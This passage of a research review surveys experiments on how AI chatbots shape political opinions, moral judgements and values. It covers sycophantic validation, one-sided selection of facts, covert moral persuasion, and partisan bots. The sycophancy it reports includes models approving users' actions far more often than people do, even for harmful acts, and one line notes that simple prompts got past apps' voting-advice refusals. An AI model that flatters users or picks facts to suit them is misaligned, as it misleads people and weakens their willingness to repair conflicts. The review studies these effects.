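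| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot without special instructions had about the same effect as the one told to confirm people's guesses. Participants became slightly more confident, though very few had found the rule. Random sequences helped five times as many people find the rule. They also made most people lose confidence in their guesses, which was appropriate because most were still wrong.

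There are several reasons to be careful with these results. The difference in success between people who saw sequences that fit their guesses and people who saw sequences that contradicted them was small enough to be chance. Of the people who saw random sequences, 16 percent gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2 percent of those who saw sequences that fit their guesses. Most importantly, nobody attempted the puzzle without a chatbot. In Wason's original version, people chose their own sequences to test and overwhelmingly picked ones that fit their guesses, so the chatbot may have reproduced a mistake that people would have made anyway.

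The missing control also helps reconcile this experiment with the decision experiment, where an ordinary assistant improved people's accuracy. Conlon and Schwardmann compared their assistant with no advice, while Batista and Griffiths compared theirs with unbiased evidence. An assistant can be better than no advice and still much worse than unbiased evidence. Conlon and Schwardmann's assistant also gave advice, and more than a third of the considerations it raised went against the user's leaning. Batista and Griffiths's assistant supplied examples for a game, where a single example that fit the wrong guess could mislead the user.

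### One-sided facts matter more than flattery

An assistant can be sycophantic in its tone or in which facts and arguments it presents. Most of the evidence suggests that the choice of facts and arguments changes people's opinions, while a flattering tone mainly changes how much they enjoy the conversation.

Rathje and colleagues separated the effects of facts and validation in their third experiment, which used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Some of the validating and challenging chatbots gave facts about the issue, and others only expressed approval or disagreement. When the chatbots gave facts, people who talked to the validating one ended up with more extreme views than those who talked to the challenging one, as Iyer describes. There was no difference when the chatbots gave no facts. Validation, rather than facts, made the chats more enjoyable.

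The other experiments support the same conclusion. In the decision experiment, the share of supporting arguments predicted the change in the gap better than the assistant's agreeableness did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. Batista and Griffiths also tested a chatbot that was told to make people feel intelligent and correct but not told which sequences to show. Of its users, 11.8 percent found the rule, no worse than with the ordinary chatbot.

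Frantzi and colleagues likewise found no link between sycophancy and opinion change, but their evidence is weaker. They counted a conversation as sycophantic if the assistant avoided any real challenge to the user, even if it only softened its disagreement. By this standard, 98 percent of conversations with the assistant that had no assigned position were sycophantic, as were 87 percent of those with the other two assistants, which left few non-sycophantic conversations for comparison. Users in sycophantic conversations did feel more strongly that the assistant agreed with them and was persuasive.

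If this pattern holds, removing compliments from an assistant would do little to prevent polarization as long as it kept choosing facts to suit each user. Users would also struggle to notice the problem. Participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, users who suspect sycophancy are much harder to mislead, but people who take agreement as a sign of fairness have no reason to suspect it.

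### Assistants that argue back

Researchers have also built assistants to argue against each user's views instead of mirroring them. In terms of the opinion models, such an assistant has a slope below 0, because it makes a more conservative case to liberals than to conservatives.

In the best-known early example, from 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand showed that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo could durably reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories, as Frantzi and colleagues recount. That study changed expectations about what a chatbot could do, but the model had instructions to challenge the belief. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* later reported a two-wave experiment with 1,968 people, which tested whether GPT-4 could shift political attitudes in either direction and found that it only weakened them. Rathje and colleagues, by contrast, found an increase in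 certainty, so a chatbot's ability to harden opinions may depend on the issue, the model or the instructions.

*Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) examined whether the manner of disagreement matters. In two experiments, 1,035 Americans rated their views on gun regulation, energy policy, the budget deficit and aid to Ukraine. Each then discussed the issue on which they were most extreme with a version of GPT-4o mini that argued against them. One version was blunt. A second was receptive, acknowledging the user's points and hedging its own. A third was receptive and also practised "active listening" by asking questions and showing interest in the user's reasons. A control group talked about firefighters.

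Across both experiments, the blunt version and the one that listened made people's views on the issue itself less extreme than the control did by almost the same amount, about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Across all the groups combined, views became more moderate by about 0.6 points on average, but the comparison with the control is essential because the researchers had picked each person's most extreme answer, and an unusually extreme answer tends to be milder the second time anyway.

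The assistant's manner did affect hostility. In the first experiment, people who had talked to the receptive version felt clearly warmer toward those who disagreed with them than people who had talked to the blunt one, but no warmer than people who had talked about firefighters. The blunt assistant therefore seems to have made users colder toward their opponents while arguing for their opponents' position. An assistant can evidently reduce polarization on an issue and increase affective polarization in the same conversation.

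The version that listened also did better than the blunt one on several other measures. Its users became more willing to admit that they might be wrong and to talk to people who disagreed with them. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to design such an assistant, but it is weaker evidence about existing products, which don't usually argue against whatever the user believes. Brady and Finkel's objection also applies, since a company that sells attention may have little reason to offer an assistant like this.

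### What the designs can and cannot settle

The experiments differ in what they compare an assistant with, which partly explains why their conclusions sound so different.

| Experiment | Control group | Assistant | Conversation | Main outcome | Result for an ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chat | Ordinary or more sycophantic | About 3 minutes | Gap between opposite leanings | Gap narrowed |
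| Rathje and colleagues | Chat about pets | Ordinary, validating or challenging | Brief | Extremity and certainty | No significant rise in extremity |
| Batista and Griffiths | None without AI | Ordinary or instructed in four ways | Three rounds | Finding a rule, and confidence | Few found the rule, but confidence rose |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Chat about travel | Six ordinary models | About 10 minutes | Views on 65 proposals | Gap between parties unchanged |
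| Frantzi and colleagues | Recording of own views | Ordinary, or told to hold a position | About 10 minutes, spoken | View on feminism | Gap narrowed and average shifted |
| Hruschka and Appel | Chat about firefighters | Told to disagree, in three styles | At least six messages | Extremity and warmth toward opponents | Not tested |

Four experiments compared an ordinary assistant with a control group, and none found that the assistant significantly widened the gap between opposing sides or made people more extreme. The most worrying results come from assistants told to validate the user, or from the number puzzle, which has no comparison with people working alone.

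The controls aren't equivalent, however. People who chat about pets or travel spend no time on the political issue, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the assistant's arguments from the effect of thinking about the issue for ten minutes. If thinking about an issue tends to harden people's views, the experiment could overstate how much the assistant hardens them. Frantzi and colleagues partly avoided this problem by having the control group state their opinions aloud, though only briefly.

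A short conversation with a stranger is also an easy test for an assistant. Participants had no long history with the assistant, and it had no memory of them. They talked about subjects that researchers had chosen, usually for pay, and most answered the final questions immediately afterwards. The results can't show what happens when someone returns to the same assistant every day with the same grievance. They also can't show how much of a change remains weeks later, which in the opinion models determines whether small effects build up or fade.

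A field experiment lasting months could answer some of these questions, but none seems to have reported results yet. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a 2026 research proposal, states that nobody has adequately tested the competing explanations in ordinary use over a politically meaningful period. It proposes to follow 600 to 900 adults for six months. One group would use an assistant freely, another would use one instructed to present several perspectives, and a control group would have no access. The researchers would measure hostility between political camps, positions on eight to ten policy areas, and people's confidence in their beliefs.

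Such a trial would be hard to run well. According to the proposal itself, people in the control group might use other assistants, and people in the other groups might hardly use the one they get. Both would make the groups more alike and could hide a real effect. The control group would also become harder to recruit each year, because fewer people would be able or willing to go six months without an assistant.

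## Experiments on moral judgement and values

People who ask an assistant about a quarrel are usually involved in it. They have a self-image to protect, and the assistant gets only their side of the story. Flattery could therefore do more harm in these conversations than in the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, where an ordinary assistant narrowed the gap about as much in moral tasks as in others. An assistant can also affect moral judgement by changing which considerations people think matter in any quarrel.

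### How often assistants approve of what users did

The best-known study of personal quarrels is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, published in Science in March 2026. They first compared 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, with people. They gave the models 3,027 requests for general advice, 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and measured how often the replies approved of what the user had done.

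| Messages | Approval by people | Average approval by models |
|---|---|---|
| General advice | 39% | about 87% |
| Reddit posts | 0% | 51% |
| Harmful acts | not measured | 47% |

Cheng and colleagues report that the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. This is almost certainly a difference in percentage points rather than a relative increase, though they don't say which. Their chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate, and the average difference for general advice is 48. Adding 48 points to the human rate of 39 percent gives the 87 percent in the table, while a relative increase of 48 percent would give only 58 percent. For the Reddit posts, a relative increase can't be calculated because the human rate was 0.

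That figure is 0 because the researchers kept only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault. The rates for general advice and harmful acts also leave out replies that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. For general advice, this left the typical model with only 885 replies. When Cheng, Lee and colleagues also counted the unclear replies, in a 2025 preprint with the same title, nearly all the models still approved more often than people did.

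### What approval does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments, whose plans they had published in advance, with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes. The forum had found the writer at fault in each, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that either took their side or explained why they were wrong. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as leaving someone out, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

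The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after an approving reply than after a disapproving one, on scales from 1 to 7. Willingness to repair combines apologizing, making things better and changing one's behaviour.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair | Wish to use the adviser again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
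| Imagined dispute, varying the stated source | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, this made people about 25 percent more certain that they were right, 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship and 13 percent more inclined to return. The effects were smaller than in the imagined disputes, probably because people already know a lot about their own conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50 percent apologized or admitted fault after an approving reply, compared with 75 percent after a disapproving one.

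A warm, human tone did not change how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. Telling them that a person had written the reply didn't either, although it made them trust the reply more. This fits the evidence from political experiments that the content of an answer matters more than its tone. Fewer than a tenth of the approving chatbot's replies addressed the other person's perspective, so its users read little that might have changed their minds. Yet participants described the approving and disapproving chatbots as objective or unbiased about equally often.

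### An ally compared with a critic

In their preprint, Cheng and colleagues report telling one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one, and included no neutral chatbot or group without AI.

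The reported percentages imply that people in the live chats rated how right they were at about 5.2 after talking to the ally and 4.2 after talking to the critic. Without a no-AI control, we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and say that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

The ally resembles real products. Given the same conversations, GPT-4o and GPT-5 approved of users' actions at rates close to the ally's and far from the critic's. The experiment is thus good evidence that more critical assistants would leave people less sure of themselves, but not that existing assistants leave people surer than they would be on their own.

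A later study suggests that the critic caused much of the difference. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. After a single conversation about a conflict, the 1,099 participants blamed the other person about equally whichever chatbot they had used, and were equally able to consider that person's point of view. In a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than people whose chatbot challenged them, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one. Neither study directly repeats the earlier experiments, because Ibrahim and colleagues didn't measure willingness to apologize.

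The three-week trial found that users of the sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. If people therefore talk to friends about fewer of their quarrels, they will hear less of the disagreement that friends provide.

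### Assistants with a moral outlook

An assistant can influence people's moral views without taking anyone's side. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o follow either deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even if they have good results, or utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas with one of these two versions and gave their own verdict after each.

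The researchers scored the two outlooks separately, using a standard method called process dissociation. All the dilemmas involve a harmful act. In ten of them the act does enough good to outweigh the harm, so the outlooks conflict. In the other ten it doesn't, so both outlooks reject it. The scores are

outcome score = share of acts rejected when the outlooks agree − share rejected when they conflict

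rule score = share rejected when the outlooks conflict / (1 − outcome score)

If someone rejects nine of the ten acts when the outlooks agree and five of the ten when they conflict, their outcome score is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and their rule score is 0.5/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.83. The same person can score high on both the outcome and rule measures.

In the first study, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone, with an assistant a week later, and alone again two weeks after that. The table gives average scores, rescaled so that one point is roughly one standard deviation.

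| Assistant | Score measured | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Rule score | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Outcome-based | Outcome score | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

About 72 percent of the first shift and 81 percent of the second remained after two weeks. However, participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may simply have remembered their earlier verdicts.

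The second study, with 274 Americans, included a no-AI control group. Compared with people who judged the dilemmas alone, users of the rule-based assistant had rule scores 0.77 standard deviations higher, and users of the outcome-based assistant had outcome scores 0.67 standard deviations higher. These effects are large for a session of conversations, but each assistant was instructed to argue from a single outlook every time.

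Participants in the second study then rated 11 proposed policies that they had not discussed with the assistant. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rule-based assistant, by strengthening people's commitment to rules, reduced agreement with ten of the policies by 0.22 to 0.52 points on a seven-point scale. It also reduced people's intention to vote for all 11. The policies included abortion rights and a ban on most private gun ownership, but also compulsory military service and the torture of terrorists, so the shift wasn't simply to the left or right. All the policies were new laws, and Lyu and colleagues think people who focus on rules prefer to avoid active changes that might do wrong. Strengthening people's focus on outcomes had no significant effect on their policy views.

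The policy results are less certain than the shift in outlook. The researchers multiplied the assistant's effect on people's rule scores by the link between rule scores and policy views. That link is only a correlation, and people with high rule scores may differ from others in many ways.

If everyone used an assistant with the same outlook, the whole population could move in one direction. A shift of 0.77 standard deviations would make the average person more committed to rules than about 78 percent of people had been before. The estimated shift on gun ownership was 0.22 points, which might move supporters of the ban from 6 to 5.78 and opponents from 2 to 1.78. The gap would still be 4 points, but a narrowly supported proposal could lose its majority.

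Assistants with the same moral outlook can also shift a population's average view without making people more alike. In the first study, the standard deviation of rule scores among users of the rule-based assistant hardly changed, from 0.87 before the conversations to 0.84 just after. Among users of the outcome-based assistant, the standard deviation of outcome scores rose from 0.78 to 0.95. If two camps used assistants with different outlooks, they could move apart. Lyu and colleagues in effect produced this result by randomly assigning people to the two assistants. The two groups began with nearly the same scores and differed by at least 0.9 standard deviations on each score after the conversations.

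An assistant can also be set up to pull moral judgements toward the middle. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were, from 1 to 9. Their chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. After five-minute conversations, the ratings that started above 5 fell from an average of 7.48 to 6.98, and those that started below 5 rose from 3.19 to 4.44. Both changes were still present two weeks later, while conversations on nonmoral subjects did not change the ratings. Participants found this chatbot and the one that discussed nonmoral subjects equally convincing, which suggests that they didn't notice the attempt to influence them.

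### A shift toward personal concerns

Most people use assistants that have no instruction to promote a moral outlook. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether such assistants still change what people value. The researchers asked 200 Americans to advise strangers facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when their partner likes where they live now. Before advising on one dilemma, some participants talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a control group read a fixed, AI-written summary of the considerations. The researchers told the models to help people think without recommending anything, and their instructions named no values.

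After each dilemma, participants completed a questionnaire about their values. Rahman and colleagues calculated "personal focus" as the importance people gave to independence, new experiences, achievement and power, minus the importance they gave to security, tradition and the welfare of others. Compared with the control group, personal focus rose by 0.43 points on a six-point scale with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, or about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. Most of the change came from people giving more importance to achievement and power, while the importance they gave to the welfare of others fell little.

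The three assistants moved people in nearly the same direction, so switching between them would probably not have prevented the shift. This could be because the models share a leaning, such as the preference for growth over connection that Chen and colleagues found. But the conversations took several minutes longer than reading the summary, and Rahman and colleagues can't rule out that the extra time and effort caused some of the change.

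Rahman and colleagues found little sign that moving in the same direction brought people's values closer together. Right after the conversations, people who had talked to an assistant differed slightly more in which values they put first than the control group did. One task later, they differed less than the control group in how strongly they ranked some values above others, partly because differences in the control group had grown, but they still didn't agree more on which values came first. Their written advice borrowed words and ideas from their own conversations, but it was no more alike across people. With only 50 people per group, the study could have missed a small convergence.

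The shift in personal focus had also disappeared by the next dilemma, which participants worked through without AI. The effects that Lyu and Teng measured lasted two weeks, but in those studies the assistants argued for a position and people later judged the same cases. Rahman and colleagues used assistants with no position and then gave people a new case, which is a harder test of whether a change carries over. Even a brief shift could matter to someone who decides whether to take the job while still talking to the assistant. Such a shift is unlikely to change a society's values unless repeated use makes it last, which nobody has yet tested.

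### Two people in the same quarrel

Sycophancy and a shared way of weighing values can both affect how an assistant judges the same dispute. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four assistants 1,000 conflicts from the Reddit forum, each told once from each side. In one conflict, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In her version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to take a much-needed night out with colleagues. An assistant told both that they were not at fault.

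Suppose the mother and the teenager rate the blame for their quarrel from 0 (entirely the teenager's fault) to 10 (entirely the mother's). The mother chooses 3 and the teenager chooses 8. Each asks an assistant, is told they bear none of the blame, and moves a fifth of the way toward the assistant's answer. Suppose also that each conversation raises personal focus by 0.4 points, about as much as in the study by Rahman and colleagues.

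| | Mother | Teenager | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame, before | 3.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Blame, after each hears "not at fault" | 2.4 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Blame, if both had heard an answer of 8 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Personal focus, before | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Personal focus, after | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The assistant's answers on blame are 10 points apart, while the users' views are only 5 points apart, so its slope is 2. On political questions, the assistants in earlier tests mostly had slopes below 1. Personal quarrels are different because people who ask whether they were wrong usually have some doubt, so a complete acquittal is more one-sided than their own view. A longer reply that took the user's side but explained the other person's reasons might score 4 for the mother and 7 for the teenager, which would bring them closer together.

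The mother's and the teenager's values shift in the same direction. The mother may think more about the rest she deserves and the teenager about the care they are entitled to, and both may think less about what they owe each other. The assistant tells each user that they are right in their own quarrel, and all users learn to frame quarrels the same way. The mother and teenager disagree more about who was to blame, but they argue in more similar terms than their verdicts suggest.

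How often an assistant acquits both sides depends on whether people use its consumer app or its developer interface. DeepSeek acquitted both sides in 43 percent of conflicts in its app and in 82.3 percent through the developer interface. ChatGPT did so 24.2 percentage points more often in its app. Most studies of sycophancy use the developer interface, so their rates may be too high or too low for ordinary users. Klem and Peters allowed only two verdicts, "at fault" and "not at fault", so some double acquittals could mean that the assistant blamed nobody.

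No experiment has yet followed both people in a real quarrel, and the participants in the study by Rahman and colleagues were advising strangers. But the gap over blame and the shared shift toward personal concerns may be connected. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the sycophantic chatbot gave advice that was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the neutral and challenging ones did, so making assistants less sycophantic might reduce both effects.

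## Which assistants people choose and what companies gain from offering them

In the opinion models, camps that use different assistants can move apart if the assistants' neutral points are further apart than the camps are. Whether this happens in real life depends on how people choose among assistants and what companies gain from offering them.

### Choosing a fact-checker by its politics

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) let 293 Americans choose between two fact-checking chatbots. Both ran on GPT-5.1, but one searched left-leaning news outlets and had instructions to reflect left-leaning principles, while the other did the same for the right. Participants saw example sources for each bot, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, but the bots weren't labeled liberal or conservative. Participants rated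 how much they trusted eight political headlines, half of them false, on a five-point scale. They asked their chosen bot about each headline and then rated it again.

Among liberals, 88.8 percent chose the left-leaning bot, as did 75.4 percent of moderates, while 64.2 percent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. The experiment didn't include a neutral bot, so it can't show how many people would have preferred one. Preliminary research that He and colleagues cite suggests that Republicans on X tend to pick Grok over the more neutral Perplexity for fact-checks.

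The choice of bot had only a small effect on accuracy. Across this experiment and a companion one, the left-leaning bot correctly labelled 88 to 91 percent of true headlines, and the right-leaning bot 80 to 86 percent. Both did slightly better on false headlines. Participants mostly believed the bot. On average, their trust in a true headline rose by 1.09 points when the bot correctly confirmed it and fell by 1.02 points when the bot wrongly called it false.

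These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the choice of bot matters. Suppose one bot correctly judges 90 percent of true headlines, the other 83 percent, and both call the rest "false". Trust in true headlines then rises by about 0.88 points among users of the first bot and 0.73 among users of the second. Both groups move toward the truth, and a gap of 0.15 points opens between them. The real gap is probably smaller, because some of the mistakes were verdicts of "unverifiable", which did less damage.

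Conservatives ended up trusting true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press slightly less than liberals did, although both groups started with similar levels of trust. Errors by the right-leaning bot can't explain this, because the comparison includes only correct verdicts. He and colleagues suggest that conservatives may distrust fact-checking sites such as Snopes, which both bots had to cite where possible. That requirement probably also kept the two bots in close agreement on the facts, and a company building a partisan assistant could leave it out.

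In the companion experiment, 412 people used both bots, and the bot's politics made little difference to how much they changed their minds. The main exception was that participants' trust in true but politically unwelcome headlines rose less when the bot seemed politically distant from them.

Incomplete sorting also limits the effect on the gap between camps. About 89 percent of liberals and 36 percent of conservatives used the left-leaning bot, a difference of 53 percentage points. The average neutral points that the two camps encounter are therefore only 53 percent as far apart as the neutral points of the two bots. If both bots have the same slope and it is below 1, the camps move apart only when the bots' neutral points are more than 1.9 times as far apart as the camps are at the start.

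### Liking an assistant that agrees

People also rate an assistant more highly when it shares their opinion, even if they didn't choose the assistant. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in the UK spend three to five minutes discussing a proposal with GPT-5, such as higher taxes for the rich or limits on hate speech. The researchers randomly assigned the assistant to argue for or against the proposal, and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert.

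Participants found an assistant that shared their opinion more competent, trustworthy, warm, persuasive and satisfying. Whether its personality matched theirs made little difference, and introverts trusted the introverted assistant less than extroverts did. Eder and colleagues therefore ask how much of people's satisfaction with personalized assistants comes from hearing their own opinions. But the preference was modest. The correlation between favouring a proposal and trusting the assistant that argued for it was 0.29, so opinions accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in trust.

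Participants thought the agreeing assistant was more persuasive, but their opinions changed more after talking to one that disagreed. Part of this difference may arise only because people who give unusually strong answers tend to give milder ones the second time. If the rest is real, people who choose an agreeable assistant are choosing the one less likely to change their minds. Their choice would preserve the gap between opposing camps, because they wouldn't hear arguments that might have narrowed it, but it wouldn't necessarily make anyone more extreme.

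### The assistants people actually use

Outside the laboratory, Republicans and Democrats mostly use the same few products. A February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, reported by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, found that 49 percent of Republicans and 50 percent of Democrats used chatbots, counting independents who lean toward each party. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) breaks down use by product:

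| Assistant | US adults who ever use it | Adults under 30 who ever use it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 61% |
| Gemini | 24% | 30% |
| Copilot | 17% | 17% |
| Meta AI | 14% | 14% |
| Grok | 8% | 9% |
| Claude | 6% | 10% |
| Character.ai | 3% | 7% |

Figures on which products each party's supporters use are scarcer. *From I've Heard of That to I Use It* (2025), by the market research firm EMI, reports that 56 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats had used ChatGPT in the past 30 days. The five-point difference means little because the firm's results varied widely with the pool of respondents. Still, there is no sign that conservatives avoid ChatGPT, despite its left-leaning defaults.

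People do switch assistants. YouGov's *US AI Brand Rankings Report 2026* found that the share of people who prefer Gemini rose by 6.8 points between February and July, while ChatGPT's share fell by 5.9 points but remained well ahead. This shift probably matters little for polarization, because Burn-Murdoch found that both assistants nudge people toward similar centre-left positions. A move to Grok would matter more, but Morning Consult found that awareness of Grok had risen by 7.5 points and active use by only 1.5.

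The Pew figures imply a limit on how much Grok could currently divide the parties. Republicans and people who lean Republican made up 45 percent of the sample. Even if every Grok user were one of them, only 18 percent of Republicans would use it, or about 36 percent of Republicans who use any chatbot. Suppose these people used only Grok, and everyone else used assistants that shared one neutral point. The average neutral points for the two parties would then differ by 36 percent of the distance between Grok's neutral point and the shared one. On a scale from 0 to 1, that difference would be at most 0.36, so Grok could push apart only camps that began less than 0.36 apart. Camps that began at 0.25 and 0.75 would still move closer together.

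This calculation assumes that all the assistants have the same slope and that it is below 1. It would fail if Grok exaggerated conservative users' opinions. It may also miss people who read Grok's replies to others on X but don't count themselves as Grok users.

The underlying models can favor opposite parties when forced to choose. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* ("Grok picks Republicans and OpenAI picks Democrats") (Сизов, 2026) reports a test by the research studio Convovo on almost 500 races in the 2026 US midterm elections. Through the developer interface, researchers asked two models whom to vote for and demanded a single name. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 percent.

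The consumer apps refused to answer this question, although simple prompts could get around the refusal. The Algorithms+Elections Project found outright endorsements in only 2 of 576 answers that ChatGPT gave in ordinary accounts about how to vote. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8 percent of adults use chatbots for election information, though another survey with different wording found that 40 percent had done so.

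Some openly partisan assistants aren't reliably partisan. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes political quizzes given to seven chatbots, including two from conservative social media companies. Arya, from Gab, landed in the most right-wing category of one quiz and rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20, but it gave different answers to 42.5 percent of the questions when the researchers repeated them. Truth Search, from Truth Social, cited mostly conservative outlets but still came out left of centre on both quizzes, probably because it runs on Perplexity's answer engine. Changing an assistant's sources is evidently not enough to change its conclusions.

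Supporters of different parties may not keep using the same assistants. Axios (2026) reports that Anthropic angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Disputes like this could make the choice of an assistant a sign of party loyalty, even if the assistants' answers stayed the same.

### Companions and settings

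If users choose their own characters, a company can give them different views without having a partisan brand. So far, only a minority use assistants for companionship. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April survey of 1,082 Americans, found that 14 percent had talked to an AI for companionship and 25 percent had asked one for advice on a personal matter. Only 1 percent said they had formed a deep emotional bond with one. Gottfried and colleagues found that 10 percent used chatbots for emotional support.

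The break-even formula from the opinion models shows how much such a minority could matter. Suppose 14 percent of each camp uses only a companion that exaggerates their political views, while everyone else uses an assistant with a slope of 0.8. The companion would need a slope above 2.2 to widen the overall gap in one pass, or about 1.3 if the ordinary assistants had a slope of 0.95. Most people who have tried a companion presumably also use other assistants, so the gap is less likely to widen. Even if it doesn't, the few people who rely heavily on a companion could be seriously affected.

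Surveys mostly ask what people use assistants for, so less is known about how many choose a personality or write custom instructions. Gottfried and colleagues found that about a fifth of American adults feel extremely or very confident in their ability to use a chatbot, which is less than half the number who use one. Many users may therefore never change the settings, though confidence is only indirect evidence of this. Memory is on by default in several products, so it could affect more people than any setting they have to find for themselves.

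### What users say they want

Many people say that AI makes them surer of their beliefs. In Collective Intelligence Project's *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*, which draws on an international sample of over 2,000 people, respondents compared AI with social media:

| Reported effect on important beliefs | AI | Social media |
|---|---|---|
| More certain | 44.5% | 38.5% |
| More doubtful | 4.8% | 13.9% |

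The Collective Intelligence Project attributes the difference to sycophancy, but the survey can't establish this. People might become more certain after talking to an assistant because it confirmed something true, and less certain after using social media because strangers attacked them. Self-reports also miss changes that people don't notice. Participants in the study by Eder and colleagues, for example, misjudged which assistant had influenced them more.

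In the same survey, 77.4 percent agreed that AI should offer alternative viewpoints or corrections when users discuss inaccurate topics. This is a weaker request than asking to have one's own opinions challenged, since hardly anyone thinks their own opinions are inaccurate. The survey also found that 37 percent named "validation and understanding" as a main benefit of using AI. The two wishes are compatible if people want sympathy about their feelings and correction about the facts. YouGov found that 73 percent think AI tools should not be allowed to recommend how people vote, while 8 percent think they should be.

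### Answers that both sides approve

People's ratings of actual answers are better evidence than what they say they want in general. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate answers to questions on 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control. The questions came from Reddit, and many were emotionally or politically charged. Some answers were the default responses of five models. For others, the researchers told GPT-5.4 either to argue for one side or to write a balanced answer that gave each side's perspective in a short paragraph. Each participant stated a position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it.

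The table shows average approval among people on the more conservative and the more liberal side of each issue, on a scale from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval).

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
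| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

People preferred answers that took their side, but balanced answers lowered approval by only about 0.06 points on average. The drop was much larger on some issues, at 26 percent among conservatives on abortion and 14 percent among liberals on moving police funding to social services. Some people objected to hearing the other side at all, including one who wrote of school vouchers that there "are not two sides of this coin".

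These figures also imply that mirroring a user's views gets more approval than balance only if the company guesses the user's side correctly at least 78 percent of the time. Arguing for the user's side would get an average approval of about 0.745, compared with 0.685 for a balanced answer and about 0.475 for arguing for the wrong side. Knowing someone's party may not be enough to guess correctly, because Stray and colleagues found that people often hold liberal positions on some issues and conservative positions on others. The company doesn't need to guess when a user states an opinion in the conversation, and an assistant that remembers earlier conversations well could also make guessing unnecessary.

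The study measured approval of single answers, so it doesn't show whether people would choose a balanced assistant over a partisan one. It also doesn't show that balanced answers bring opinions closer together. But balanced answers may keep both sides using the same assistant, which would prevent the kind of sorting that He and colleagues observed.

### Accuracy, attention and advertising

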